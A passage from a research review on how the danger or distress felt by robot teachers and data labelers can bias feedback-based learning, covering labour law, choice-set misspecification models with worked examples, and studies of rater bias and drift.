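A teacher beside a malfunctioning robot arm would easily meet that test if a platform had arranged the work. A labeler reading a description of torture might not, because the harm usually builds up over weeks and no single passage is an obvious danger. The treaty therefore doesn't clearly create a right to skip upsetting items, and national lawmakers would need to add one.

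The treaty is also not yet in force. It takes effect twelve months after two countries have registered their ratifications, so the earliest possible date was June 2027. It binds only the countries that ratify it. Human Rights Watch adds that negotiators ran out of time to finish a recommendation, a non-binding document that would have given governments more detailed guidance.

### Testing for child abuse imagery in Britain

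Testers who check whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material may have created an illegal image if it does. In a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, the government argues that without such tests, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed a law that would let ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test models (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). A minister's letter extends the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, 2025, in *Crime and Policing Bill*).

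The bill became law on April 29, 2026, but only certain provisions took effect on June 29, according to the law firm DWF's guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) marks the section on abuse-image generators as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force. The protection for testers also isn't automatic. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes it as a power for a minister to permit relevant organisations to hold such generators for purposes like testing. A company that starts testing shouldn't assume the Act already protects its staff.

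The images are just as disturbing to testers who have a legal defence. The defence could also expose more people to them, because it allows tests that developers previously avoided. The regulations that authorise testers would be a natural place to require small teams, automated checks where possible, and continuing care. Ministers have more leverage here than over ordinary labeling, because an organisation needs their permission before it can begin testing.

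### The gaps left by contracts and outsourcing

A crowdworker whom the law treats as self-employed may have no employer who must assess risks, limit hours or pay for treatment. The EU directive is meant to help people who are self-employed only on paper. It can do little for labelers who really run independent businesses or who work outside the EU.

A new ruling on employment status would have changed little for outsourced workers such as Sama's labelers in Kenya, who already had an employer. Their problem was that Sama managed them but depended on a client's contract, and they had little direct contact with OpenAI, which understood the material best.

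The ILO treaty addresses part of this. A country that permits intermediaries must decide which duties fall on the platform and which on the intermediary. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026) says platforms can't avoid the rules by using an intermediary. But the treaty defines a platform as an organisation that uses automated decision-making systems to arrange work. A traditional outsourcing company with managers, offices and fixed shifts may fall outside that definition, and so may the AI developer that hired it.

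Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracted labour in German food delivery, which would force platforms to employ riders directly. A similar ban in AI work would put the duty of care on a company that can change the task. It would be much harder to enforce when the developer is in California and the labelers are in Nairobi, and a developer might respond by moving the jobs. A less drastic rule would make the developer share responsibility for any content it sends to a contractor.

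### Binding rules or flexible practice?

The interviews give good reasons to want binding rules. Whether workers receive a warning currently depends on the views of one designer, who may face no consequences for leaving it out. A designer who describes the material honestly and pays people who stop may also finish later and spend more than one who does neither. A rule for everyone removes that disadvantage. A single platform's rule is weaker, because designers who dislike it can post their tasks elsewhere.

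The argument for flexible rules is that tasks and people differ. Human Rights Watch, which wanted stronger rules, reported that employers' representatives and a few governments argued for less prescriptive ones during the ILO negotiations. A legal definition of "sensitive" broad enough to cover every risk could put the same label on a racist joke and a video of a murder. Workers would learn to ignore the label, much as one task designer already ignored the platform's general statement. A blanket restriction could also take income away from people who are willing and able to do the work.

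Flexible practice is therefore better for decisions that depend on the material, such as how to word a warning, whether to blur an image, and how to mix tasks. It protects basic rights poorly, because the people who most need a right to stop are often the least able to negotiate one. A law that required only a warning would achieve little, since warnings don't seem to reduce distress and many workers can't afford to act on them.

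A sensible set of binding duties would be short. Task designers would have to name the main types of harmful content before a worker accepts a task. Workers who stop because of the content would be paid for the time they had worked and keep access to other tasks. Every contract would specify which company pays for care and for how long after the work ends. An inspector could check most of this from task descriptions, payment records and contracts, without judging how upsetting a particular text was.

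## How a teacher's risk can mislead the learning system

When people protect themselves while giving feedback, they change what the system learns. Training software normally treats their choices as evidence about the task, even when they were avoiding danger or distress. Mathematical models can show how large the resulting error could be and which remedies could correct it, but not how often such errors happen.

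### The noisy-choice model

Most systems that learn from human choices assume that people usually pick the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that one formula can cover demonstrations, comparisons, pushes and even switching a robot off:

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in the choice set

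- P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c.
- r(c) is the reward of option c, a number for how well it does the task.
- exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718.
- β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best.

With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula used in preference models.

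A learning system uses the formula to infer the reward from the person's choices. It starts with several hypotheses about the reward and a probability for each. When the person makes a choice, the system multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of that choice under the hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The bottom half of the formula adds up all the options the person could have chosen, so the designer has to specify those options. In a comparison this is easy, because the two options are on the screen. For a demonstration, designers usually assume that the person could have shown any possible movement. Jeon and colleagues warn that an unseen set of options like this may be wrong. A movement that would hit the teacher is physically possible, so under the usual assumption it counts as an option the teacher considered and rejected.

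### A path too close to the teacher's head

Suppose a robot arm can carry a part to a bin along three paths. Path A passes close to the teacher's head, path B goes around the teacher, and path C is a clumsy detour. The learner has two hypotheses about how good each path is for the task, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%.

| | Path A | Path B | Path C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward under hypothesis 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | |
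| exp(reward) | 20.09 | 7.39 | 1 | 28.47 |
| Reward under hypothesis 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| exp(reward) | 2.72 | 7.39 | 1 | 11.11 |

The teacher guides the arm by hand and rules out path A for safety, whichever hypothesis is true. That leaves B and C, so the teacher mostly shows B. With β = 1, a learner that assumes all three paths were available makes this calculation after one demonstration of B:

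1. Under hypothesis 1, the chance of B is 7.39 / 28.47, or about 26%.
2. Under hypothesis 2, it is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%.
3. The new probability of hypothesis 2 is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.259), or about 72%.

A learner given the true choice set leaves A out of both sums. The chance of B is then 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%, under either hypothesis, so the learner stays at 50%. This is correct because the hypotheses differ only about path A, and the demonstration contains no information about it.

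More data makes the mistaken learner worse. Each demonstration of B multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 2 by 28.47 / 11.11, or about 2.56. Five demonstrations multiply them by roughly 110, which brings the probability of hypothesis 2 to about 99%. After ten, the odds are about 12,000 to 1. Random slips tend to cancel out over many demonstrations, but this error accumulates because the teacher avoids A every time. An occasional demonstration of the detour, C, also multiplies the odds by 2.56, because C, like B, has the same reward under both hypotheses. Only a demonstration of A would count in favour of hypothesis 1, and the teacher never gives one.

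The error also grows faster if the designer assumes the teacher is more reliable. With β = 2, one demonstration of B raises the probability of hypothesis 2 to 88%.

If hypothesis 1 is true, the robot will later take a worse path even when nobody is nearby. It also won't have learned to avoid people's heads, only that path A is bad. If the next teacher stands beside path B, this lesson won't keep the arm away from them.

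### Assuming too many options or too few

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. For example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets would wrongly infer that they like flashy packaging and higher prices.

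In a simulation of this problem, a robot had to cross a 20-by-20 grid, with lava in some squares, to reach a goal. A simulated person showed it the best route from a limited set, and the robot inferred the person's reward from that route while assuming the person had chosen from a different set. Regret was how much less true reward this robot earned than one that knew the person's real options, so a negative figure means the mistaken robot did better.

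| Options the robot assumed | Could the person show the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

Each average covers 24 cases. The median was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to the robot's behaviour. A few very bad cases account for the high average in the last row, where the largest regret was 24.7. In one example of this kind, both routes open to the person were poor, and they chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that all the alternatives were better, so it inferred that the person wanted a long route with plenty of lava, the opposite of the truth.

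The path example belongs in the fourth row if hypothesis 1 is true, because A is then the best path and the teacher can't show it. If hypothesis 2 is true, it belongs in the second row, and the learner reaches the right conclusion with more confidence than the evidence justifies. Danger could also produce the worst case if a teacher feels safe only when guiding the arm slowly around the outside or stopping halfway, and the designer forgot to include stopping in the robot's assumed set of options. The slow route is then the worst option in that set, so the robot learns to move slowly on purpose.

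Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is zero if mistakes in both directions are equally likely and the person makes the same choice from either set. A teacher's fear breaks both conditions because it only removes options and it changes the choice. Under hypothesis 1, a teacher in no danger would have shown A about 71% of the time.

The robot is also unlikely to discover the mistake by itself. Freedman and colleagues point out that a choice outside the assumed set would reveal an error, and the robot could then fall back on some safe behaviour. A cautious teacher's choices never reveal the error, because they are all in the assumed set.

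*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) studies people whose skill limits their options. In its example, someone wants a robot arm to carry coffee upright, but the best they can do with a joystick spills 75% of it. A robot that assumes they could have shown any movement infers that they want to spill coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, with a perfectly reliable teacher, assuming too many options can make the robot completely confident in the wrong reward, while assuming too few at worst teaches it nothing.

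The two teams therefore give opposite advice. Freedman and colleagues suggest leaning towards a large assumed set, because it makes their worst case less likely, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one. Their findings on confidence also differ. In Freedman's simulations, too large a set tended to leave the robot less certain, so the false certainty in the path example won't appear every time.

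Jonnavittula and Losey's advice seems better for options that designers know are dangerous. If the teacher in the path example had felt free to use A and chose B on its merits, a learner that leaves out A would miss real evidence. That delays learning, but more information can make up for it later. The designer should still include every safe option, such as stopping, because omitting one can cause the worst case in Freedman's simulations.

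### A push away from the body

Robots traditionally treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its original plan. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argues that a push is often deliberate, since people would rather not spend effort on a robot that is doing the task correctly. The robot should therefore learn from the push and change the rest of its movement.

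The robot scores its movements on a few features, such as the cup's height above the table, and each feature has a weight. The learning works roughly like this:

1. The robot plans a path using its current weights.
2. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wants.
3. It measures how much each feature differs between the two paths.
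4. It changes the weights in proportion to those differences, so that the bent path scores better.

Suppose height has a cost weight of 0.5, which keeps the cup low. The arm swings towards the teacher's face, and the teacher shoves it up and away solely to avoid being hit. The bent path scores 0.4 higher on the height feature. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight falls by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3. After three such shoves it is −0.1, which favours carrying the cup high.

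Pushes are imprecise and can change several features by accident, so Losey and colleagues tested a version that updates only the feature that best matches the push. In this example, that feature is height, so the restriction wouldn't help.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment close to this situation. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. They were told to keep the cup away from their bodies so that coffee wouldn't spill on their clothes. The robot's model included efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but not distance from the person.

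From one starting position, the system correctly found that none of its features explained the demonstrations. From another, some people's movements also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and the system inferred with high confidence that these people were protecting it. The experiment shows that a robot can misread concern for a person's body as a preference about an object. It doesn't measure the effect of fear, because the participants were following instructions and weren't afraid.

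To catch such mistakes, Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β from the person's input instead of fixing it in advance. A low estimate means the input looks almost random under every hypothesis, probably because the robot's model lacks the feature the person cares about. When the person pushes the robot, the software compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the push was much harder than that, the robot learns little from it.

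They tested this on another 12 people who corrected a moving arm. Two tasks involved correcting a cup's height and two its angle, and in each pair the robot's model included the relevant feature in only one task. The new method led to significantly less regret than a fixed β when the feature was missing, and there was no significant difference when it was included. Participants also noticed less unintended learning.

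The method would probably catch many panicked shoves, which tend to be hard and badly aimed. It could miss a neat upward push away from the face, because that is an efficient way to raise the cup. It wouldn't help in the path example either, because hypothesis 2 explains the demonstrations of B very well.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask for clarification when its confidence is low or, in some assistive tasks, discard the correction and carry on. Discarding the correction is reasonable for learning, but carrying on could be dangerous, because an arm that returns to its old path after a self-protective push may swing back towards the person. The arm should therefore give way to every push, whether or not the software learns from it.

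A more flexible model doesn't automatically solve the problem. Mehta and Losey replace the fixed list of features with a neural network, trained to score the teacher's input above slightly altered versions of the same movement. This assumes that the teacher's input is better for the task than the altered versions, which may be wrong when the teacher pushes the arm in self-protection. In their chair example, the network receives only the arm's joint positions and the positions of objects. Without the teacher's position, it can't learn that the teacher was the reason for the push.

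### Stops and takeovers

Jeon and colleagues treat switching off a robot as a choice between letting it continue and having it stay where it is. If the teacher stops it in a panic, the robot should infer that its planned movement had a very low reward. This is partly right, because a movement that would injure the teacher is bad. The robot makes an error when it attributes the low reward to its route or speed, when the problem was the teacher's position.

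The timing of a correction could help separate these reasons. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) notes that research has focused mainly on learning from corrections after they occur, and less on why or when people decide to intervene. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to intervene, with a probability that depends on what the person expects the robot to do, how bad the outcome could be and how much effort intervening takes. A teacher within reach of the robot's arm is in more physical danger than one behind a screen, and so may intervene earlier. If the model has no separate term for personal danger, it could attribute that caution to a low opinion of the robot's work.

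Even people in no danger give imperfect corrections. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in teleoperation supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled, and their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as soft guidance, not as commands to copy. This also seems wise when the teacher is frightened, but it only slows a consistent error and doesn't remove it.

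### Labelers who skip the worst items

Labelers also have choices that the training formula leaves out, such as skipping an item.

Suppose a project has 1,000 chatbot outputs, of which 100 are severe. Workers skip 60% of the severe outputs and 5% of the rest. That leaves 40 severe outputs and 855 others, so the severe share falls from 10% to 40 / 895, or about 4.5%.

Reweighting can restore the original share. The developer counts each label 1/p times, where p is the chance that a worker labels an item of that kind. Each severe label counts 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times, and each other label counts 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05 times. The 40 severe labels then represent 100 items, and the 855 others represent 900.

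Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for this kind of correction in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, a study of how to rank chatbots. First, every kind of item must have a real chance of getting a label. Second, among items that look the same in the records, the decision to label one must not depend on what the label would be. If these conditions fail, no method can guarantee an unbiased result without further information or assumptions.

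The second condition could easily fail here. Suppose 50 of the 100 severe outputs are extreme, and labelers would call all of those and 20 of the other 50 unacceptable. The true share of unacceptable outputs is then 70%. Workers skip 45 of the extreme outputs and 15 of the milder ones, which again leaves 40. If the skipped milder outputs are typical of the milder group, labelers call 19 of the 40 unacceptable (five extreme and 14 milder), or 47.5%. Counting every label 2.5 times doesn't change that percentage.

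If the records separate extreme outputs from milder ones, the developer can restore the 70% by counting each extreme label ten times and each milder one about 1.4 times. But each of the five extreme labels then stands for ten outputs, so one careless click would move the result by ten percentage points. If workers skip every extreme output, this correction can't be made, because there are no extreme labels to reweight.

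A developer could meet the first condition by making workers label a random sample of everything, but that would take away their right to skip. It would be better to ask people who have agreed to see extreme material to label a small sample, with suitable limits and support.

Treating skipped items as bad answers would add another error. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with chatbot users, who may like an answer without copying it or pressing a button. The method estimates how likely people are to respond separately from how much they like the answer. To test it, the researchers hid some of the feedback in existing datasets, then checked the predictions against the complete data.

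On a safety dataset, treating missing feedback as dislike scored 0.55, where 1 means perfect prediction. Ordinary reweighting scored 0.59 and the new method 0.79. On a helpfulness dataset, ordinary reweighting scored 0.06, worse than the 0.12 scored with no correction. These results are a good reason to model missing feedback carefully. But the missing feedback was simulated, and a distressed labeler's reasons for skipping may be harder to predict than a user's reasons for not copying an answer.

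None of these methods repairs a label that distress has changed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that if distress shifts many labelers' choices in the same direction, averaging won't remove the effect. Suppose calm labelers choose the blander of two answers half the time, distressed labelers choose it 70% of the time, and half of all labels come from distressed people. The blander answer then wins 60% of comparisons. A preference model would score it about 0.41 higher, although calm labelers have no preference. Agreement checks could miss this because the labelers would agree with one another. The paper proposes this as a hypothesis to test and doesn't measure how often it happens.

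### Recording why feedback is missing

The simplest remedy is to record the reason for a skip or a push. A labeler could choose between "harmful content", "unclear question" and "outside my knowledge". Software could also estimate the severity of every item, including skipped ones, so that developers can calculate the weights. Labelers would need to know that no answer will reduce their pay or future tasks, or they will choose whichever reason seems safest.

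A person teaching a robot can't fill in a form while pushing its arm away. The system could record how close the arm was to the teacher and how fast it was moving, then ask afterwards, "Was that push about the task or about your safety?" If the teacher answers "safety", the software should leave the task weights unchanged and record a near miss. These reports would also provide some of the safety data that injury records lack.

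### Modelling what the person could choose

A designer who knows that path A is dangerous can remove it from the choice set, which keeps the learner's probability for hypothesis 2 at 50% in the path example. If the designer isn't sure, the learner can consider both the possibility that the teacher is avoiding A and the possibility that the teacher isn't. Suppose it starts with even odds that the teacher has ruled out A throughout. After one demonstration of B, it assigns hypothesis 2 a probability of 58%. After five, that probability is 55% instead of 99%, because the learner now assigns an 89% probability to the teacher avoiding A.

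The model can also include danger as a penalty for the teacher, separate from the task reward. If passing close to the head carries a 5-point penalty, A scores −2 under hypothesis 1 and −4 under hypothesis 2 when the learner predicts what the teacher will show. After five demonstrations of B, the probability of hypothesis 2 is only about 52%. The robot can then drop this penalty when it works alone and keep it when anyone is within reach. The size of the penalty is hard to choose and should come from experiments on how people behave under risk.

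Waiting for the teacher to reveal their limits takes too long. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person has just one good and one bad option and β is 5, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the bad one in 50 demonstrations. Their robot instead generates alternatives that the person could probably have shown, by making the demonstration noisier, simpler or less varied. Ten students tested this method with a joystick on tasks they couldn't demonstrate properly. The method recovered their goals more accurately than one that assumed they could show anything. A frightened teacher's limits are different, so the method would need new tests before anyone relied on it for teachers in danger.

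### Asking about dangerous options in simulation

The learner in the path example lacks information about path A, and simulation can supply it safely. The teacher watches animations of A and B, with nobody near the robot, and says which path does the task better. Both paths are on the screen, so the designer no longer has to guess which options the teacher was choosing between.

Each time the teacher prefers A, the odds of hypothesis 1 rise by a factor of 2.72, and each time they prefer B, the odds fall by the same factor. If a learner has already seen five demonstrations of B and assigns 99% probability to hypothesis 2, the teacher must choose A five more times than B before hypothesis 1 becomes more likely than hypothesis 2, so it is better to ask for the teacher's preferences early.

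The animation has to show clearly that nobody is within reach, or the teacher may keep avoiding A to protect someone they imagine is there. A second question could show a person beside the path, which would teach the robot when to avoid it.

This remedy doesn't transfer well to labeling, because a simulated description of abuse is still a description of abuse. Labelers could instead judge a short summary or a general rule, such as whether a chatbot should ever give certain instructions. Their answers would show what they want in principle, but someone would still have to check whether a particular output breaks the rule.

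## Measured effects of danger and distress on feedback

Formal models show how fear or distress could mislead a learning system, but whether people at risk give different feedback has to be measured. No published experiment seems to have varied the danger to a robot's teachers and compared what they taught, or varied labelers' distress and compared their labels. The available evidence comes from studies of related questions, such as how people gamble with points or how targets of online abuse rate insults.

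### Choices under risk

The noisy-choice model can never predict that most people will choose the worse of two options, because even random choices would split equally between them. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) tested whether most people choose the worse option when the choice involves risk.

In one task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, averaging 21 points. Most of the 50 people who answered online preferred the stable tower. Ten others built towers with the real arm and chose the stable one in 75% of trials.

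Kwon and colleagues explain this with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities:

v(R) = R^α for gains, and −λ(−R)^b for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

- v(R) is how much a reward of R feels worth.
- α and b lie between 0 and 1. Low values make large gains or losses feel less different from small ones.
- λ (lambda) is the extra weight of losses. Above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.
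- w(p) is how likely an outcome with probability p feels. When γ (gamma) is below 1, small chances feel larger than they are. Gains and losses can have different values of γ.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the person judges the probabilities correctly. The stable tower feels worth √20, or about 4.5, and the unstable one 0.2 × √105, or about 2.0. If these values replace the rewards in the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, the formula predicts that 92% of people choose the stable tower, compared with 27% under the ordinary model.

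In the laboratory, prospect theory's better predictions also helped the robot get in people's way less, and people finished their towers faster.

In a second study, 30 people imagined driving to return a rental car when a traffic light turned yellow. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would mean a fine for a late return. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating would cost less on average. Prospect theory predicted these choices much more accurately than the noisy-choice model. When the chance was 95% and stopping was the right choice, the two models were equally accurate.

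A robot's teacher might overreact to danger in the same way. If γ is 0.69 for losses, the teacher treats a 1% chance of being hit by the arm as about 4%. If losses also count double, the teacher acts as though the danger were about eight times as great. These values are illustrative. A learner that doesn't account for this distortion could wrongly infer that the task requires the extra caution.

The experiments don't show how large this effect would be in teaching. Participants risked points or imaginary fines, and they weren't training the robot. The options were also nearly tied. When one option in the driving study was clearly better, people chose it 93% of the time. This suggests that moderate risks mainly affect close decisions, though a possible injury may influence people more than a lost game.

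### A safety driver's caution

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a two-seat electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The car's reward was the distance it travelled before the safety driver took control, so the driver's caution directly affected the training. With the best image-processing method, the car learned the route after 11 training runs, which took 15 minutes.

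Suppose the car drifts slowly towards the edge of the road. A calm driver takes over after 30 metres and a nervous one after 20, so the same steering gets a third less reward with the nervous driver. This may do little harm if the driver is equally nervous everywhere, because the car can still learn which steering is better. Taking over early could even help, since ending runs conservatively led to better driving in a simulator.

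Caution is a bigger problem when it is uneven. A driver who takes over early beside a ditch but not beside a hedge teaches the car to keep away from the ditch, even when the car is safely in its lane.

Kendall and colleagues made some allowance for the driver. The car explored by adding random variation to its steering and speed. Gentle variation was easier for the driver to anticipate, but wider variation gave the car more varied experience. The driver could also undo a run that ended for a reason other than bad driving, such as another car needing the road. A driver could do the same for a run they had ended out of needless fear, but only if they recognised that the fear was needless. The researchers didn't measure fear or compare drivers, so their experiment shows how a driver's caution can affect the reward but not how large the effect is.

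*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) found that people tend to take over from a robot near their own boundary of what looks safe, which may differ from the robot's. They intervened in 397 states that a standard controller classified as safe, and in 115 that a more conservative controller classified as safe. A robot can prevent false alarms by learning each person's boundary, but if it simply obeys that boundary, it will be as cautious as its supervisor.

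*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) presents a method for training robots when people step in too late. It uses limited information about the delay to work out which earlier states the robot should have avoided. In simulation, it outperformed methods that ignored delays. A frightened teacher would more often step in too early, so a similar correction would need an estimate of how early.

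*Q-OIL* depends less on when the person takes over. It gives the robot a bonus for the person's correction but keeps that bonus out of its estimate of long-term reward, and the bonus matters less as takeovers become rare. A takeover therefore doesn't have to count as a failure, which limits the damage from a needless one, although the robot still partly imitates whatever the person did.

In the *Q-OIL* data, stalled progress predicted takeovers better than the quality of the robot's immediate action did. The robot was simulated and couldn't hurt anyone, so this result may not hold for frightened people.

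### Correcting good and bad robots

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to real teaching. Sixty people supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes, and corrected it by hand when they thought it was going wrong. They believed the arm was learning from them, but it followed a script. The arm succeeded in 25% of trials for half the participants and in 75% for the others.

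| | Mostly failing robot | Mostly successful robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Over the 64 trials each person saw, these rates amount to about five missed failures and almost no needless corrections with the mostly failing robot, compared with less than one missed failure and about five needless corrections with the mostly successful robot. A missed failure is worse for learning because the system may treat silence as approval.

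Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that people judge a good robot more strictly than a poor one. Tiredness could also explain the result, since the poor robot needed three times as many corrections, but people missed more failures in the first half of the experiment than in the second.

The experiment shows that the robot's behaviour can change people's feedback even when the task stays the same. Wang and colleagues varied the robot's success rate and how easy its movements were to read, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of danger. People let a clumsy arm continue for longer than a skilled one. A clumsy arm may seem more dangerous, but if people were afraid of it, the fear didn't make them intervene sooner.

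The closest available comparison of local and remote control is *From Canada to Japan* (2025), in which people controlled one robot nearby and another about 10,000 kilometres away. On a safety scale where 7 meant harmful, they rated the remote robot 2.71 and the local one 3.46. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the two robots were different machines. The ratings also don't show whether distance would change what people teach. Testing that would require comparing their demonstrations or corrections.

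### Past abuse and toxicity ratings

Distress could affect labels by changing people's judgment, reducing their effort, leading them to skip items, or driving the most affected people out of the work. The effect on judgment has the most evidence, though much of it comes from people who don't label for a living.

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 Americans each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. After accounting for age, politics and other traits, the researchers found that people who had been targets of toxic content had 1.483 times the odds of rating a comment toxic, while people who had seen others targeted had 0.780 times the odds.

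If someone who has neither been a target of abuse nor witnessed it rates 30% of comments toxic, a similar person who has only been a target would rate about 39% toxic, and one who has only witnessed abuse would rate about 25% toxic. Someone who has been both a target and a witness would rate about 33% toxic, because the two effects partly cancel.

The results suggest that being attacked makes people more sensitive to abuse, while watching it makes them less so. But they don't show that labeling has either effect, for several reasons:

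- Participants reported experiences from their online lives, not from labeling work.
- People who spend time on rough forums may have been more tolerant of insults before they joined.
- Someone with a broad idea of abuse may both rate more comments toxic and remember more attacks on themselves. This could explain the result for targets, but not the one for witnesses, who should then also have higher odds.
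- Kumar and colleagues asked about past experience after the rating task, so the comments could have influenced the answers.
- A warning let people decline the task beforehand, so some of the most sensitive people may be missing.

By contrast, *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 2,622 Germans and Americans, people who reported having been targets or witnesses of hate speech were no more likely than others to want a post or its sender punished. The two studies measured different things, since a person can find a comment toxic and still want it to stay online. Still, their different results are a good reason not to use Kumar's figures as a general correction for labelers' backgrounds.

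### Judgments that change during the work

Munzert and colleagues also looked for changes within a session. Each participant judged eight invented posts. Participants rated the second to eighth posts as less hateful than the first, on average, but were more willing to delete them. So the same exposure could make a dataset look more lenient or stricter, depending on whether labelers rate posts or decide what to do with them.

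The drop in ratings may come from people comparing posts rather than from emotional numbing. They have nothing to compare the first post with, and may give more moderate ratings once they have seen a worse one. A few practice posts at the start would help separate these explanations.

Random assignment gives firmer evidence of a change in attitudes. Munzert and colleagues asked a random half of the participants about free speech before they saw the posts and the other half afterwards. Support for letting people express deeply offensive opinions was about 8 percentage points lower among those asked afterwards. Brief exposure therefore changed opinions relevant to labeling, but the researchers didn't measure how long the change lasted.

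In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested 199 moderators at an outsourcing company, who do similar work for a living. The moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, and later judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Repetition had about the same effect on true and false headlines.

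In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some rated the headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them, which removed the effect for false headlines. Labelers who check facts for their job may therefore already have some protection, while those who first read the same claims for another purpose may be more vulnerable. The effect probably comes from familiarity rather than distress, so exposure can change a labeler's judgment without upsetting them.

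Hate speech may also reduce empathy. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* found that about 15 minutes of hate speech weakened participants' response to someone else's pain in a brain region involved in understanding other people's minds. This makes numbing more plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether people with a weaker brain response give different labels.

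There are few direct reports from labelers. One of the seven people who worked for Schmer-Galunder and colleagues said it was "very difficult to remain unbiased" about far-right politics. Another was bothered by anti-queer comments but was used to seeing them online. Some workers in the AURA study also reported clouded judgment. These reports show that labelers notice a problem, but not in which direction their labels shifted.

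### Tired labelers and ordinary drift

Labels can drift even when the material is harmless. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the emotional tone of texts in batches. The average length of a run of identical labels rose from 1.4–1.5 at the start to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. Two of them also began producing more runs of five or more identical labels in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply.

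Fatigue is a likely explanation, but a change in the texts could produce a similar pattern. If three labels are equally common and appear in random order, the average run of identical labels is 1.5 items. If one label makes up 60% of the total and the others 20% each, the average run is about 1.8. Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by showing people the same items again.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) asked labelers to mark annoying phrasing in research papers. Two people each labelled 80 items a second time without knowing it, and gave the same label to 61 and 67 of them. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and for one labeler the changes in each direction were almost equal in number. The other labeler marked 5.6% of items "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day, but the rate stayed flat within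 each batch.

If a labeler's rate can nearly double between batches of harmless text, a similar change after a week of abusive text wouldn't prove that distress caused it. A comparison group is needed to measure how much people's labels vary without exposure to abusive text.

Most datasets can't support this kind of test. For example, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) required a labeler whose accuracy changed over time. It used 24,783 labeled tweets but simulated fatigue, because nobody had recorded how accurate each labeler was over a controlled sequence. The simulated fatigue curve is useful for testing software but isn't evidence about people.

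Schmer-Galunder's labelers reported that toxic comments made them willing to work less. This is still the most direct evidence that harmful text reduces effort, but the researchers didn't compare hours worked on toxic and milder batches. Labelers also agreed less about some qualities when a batch was more toxic. Qualities such as compassion were almost absent from those batches, and labelers searched for any example they could find, so the lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean they were upset or careless.

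### Skipped items and missing people

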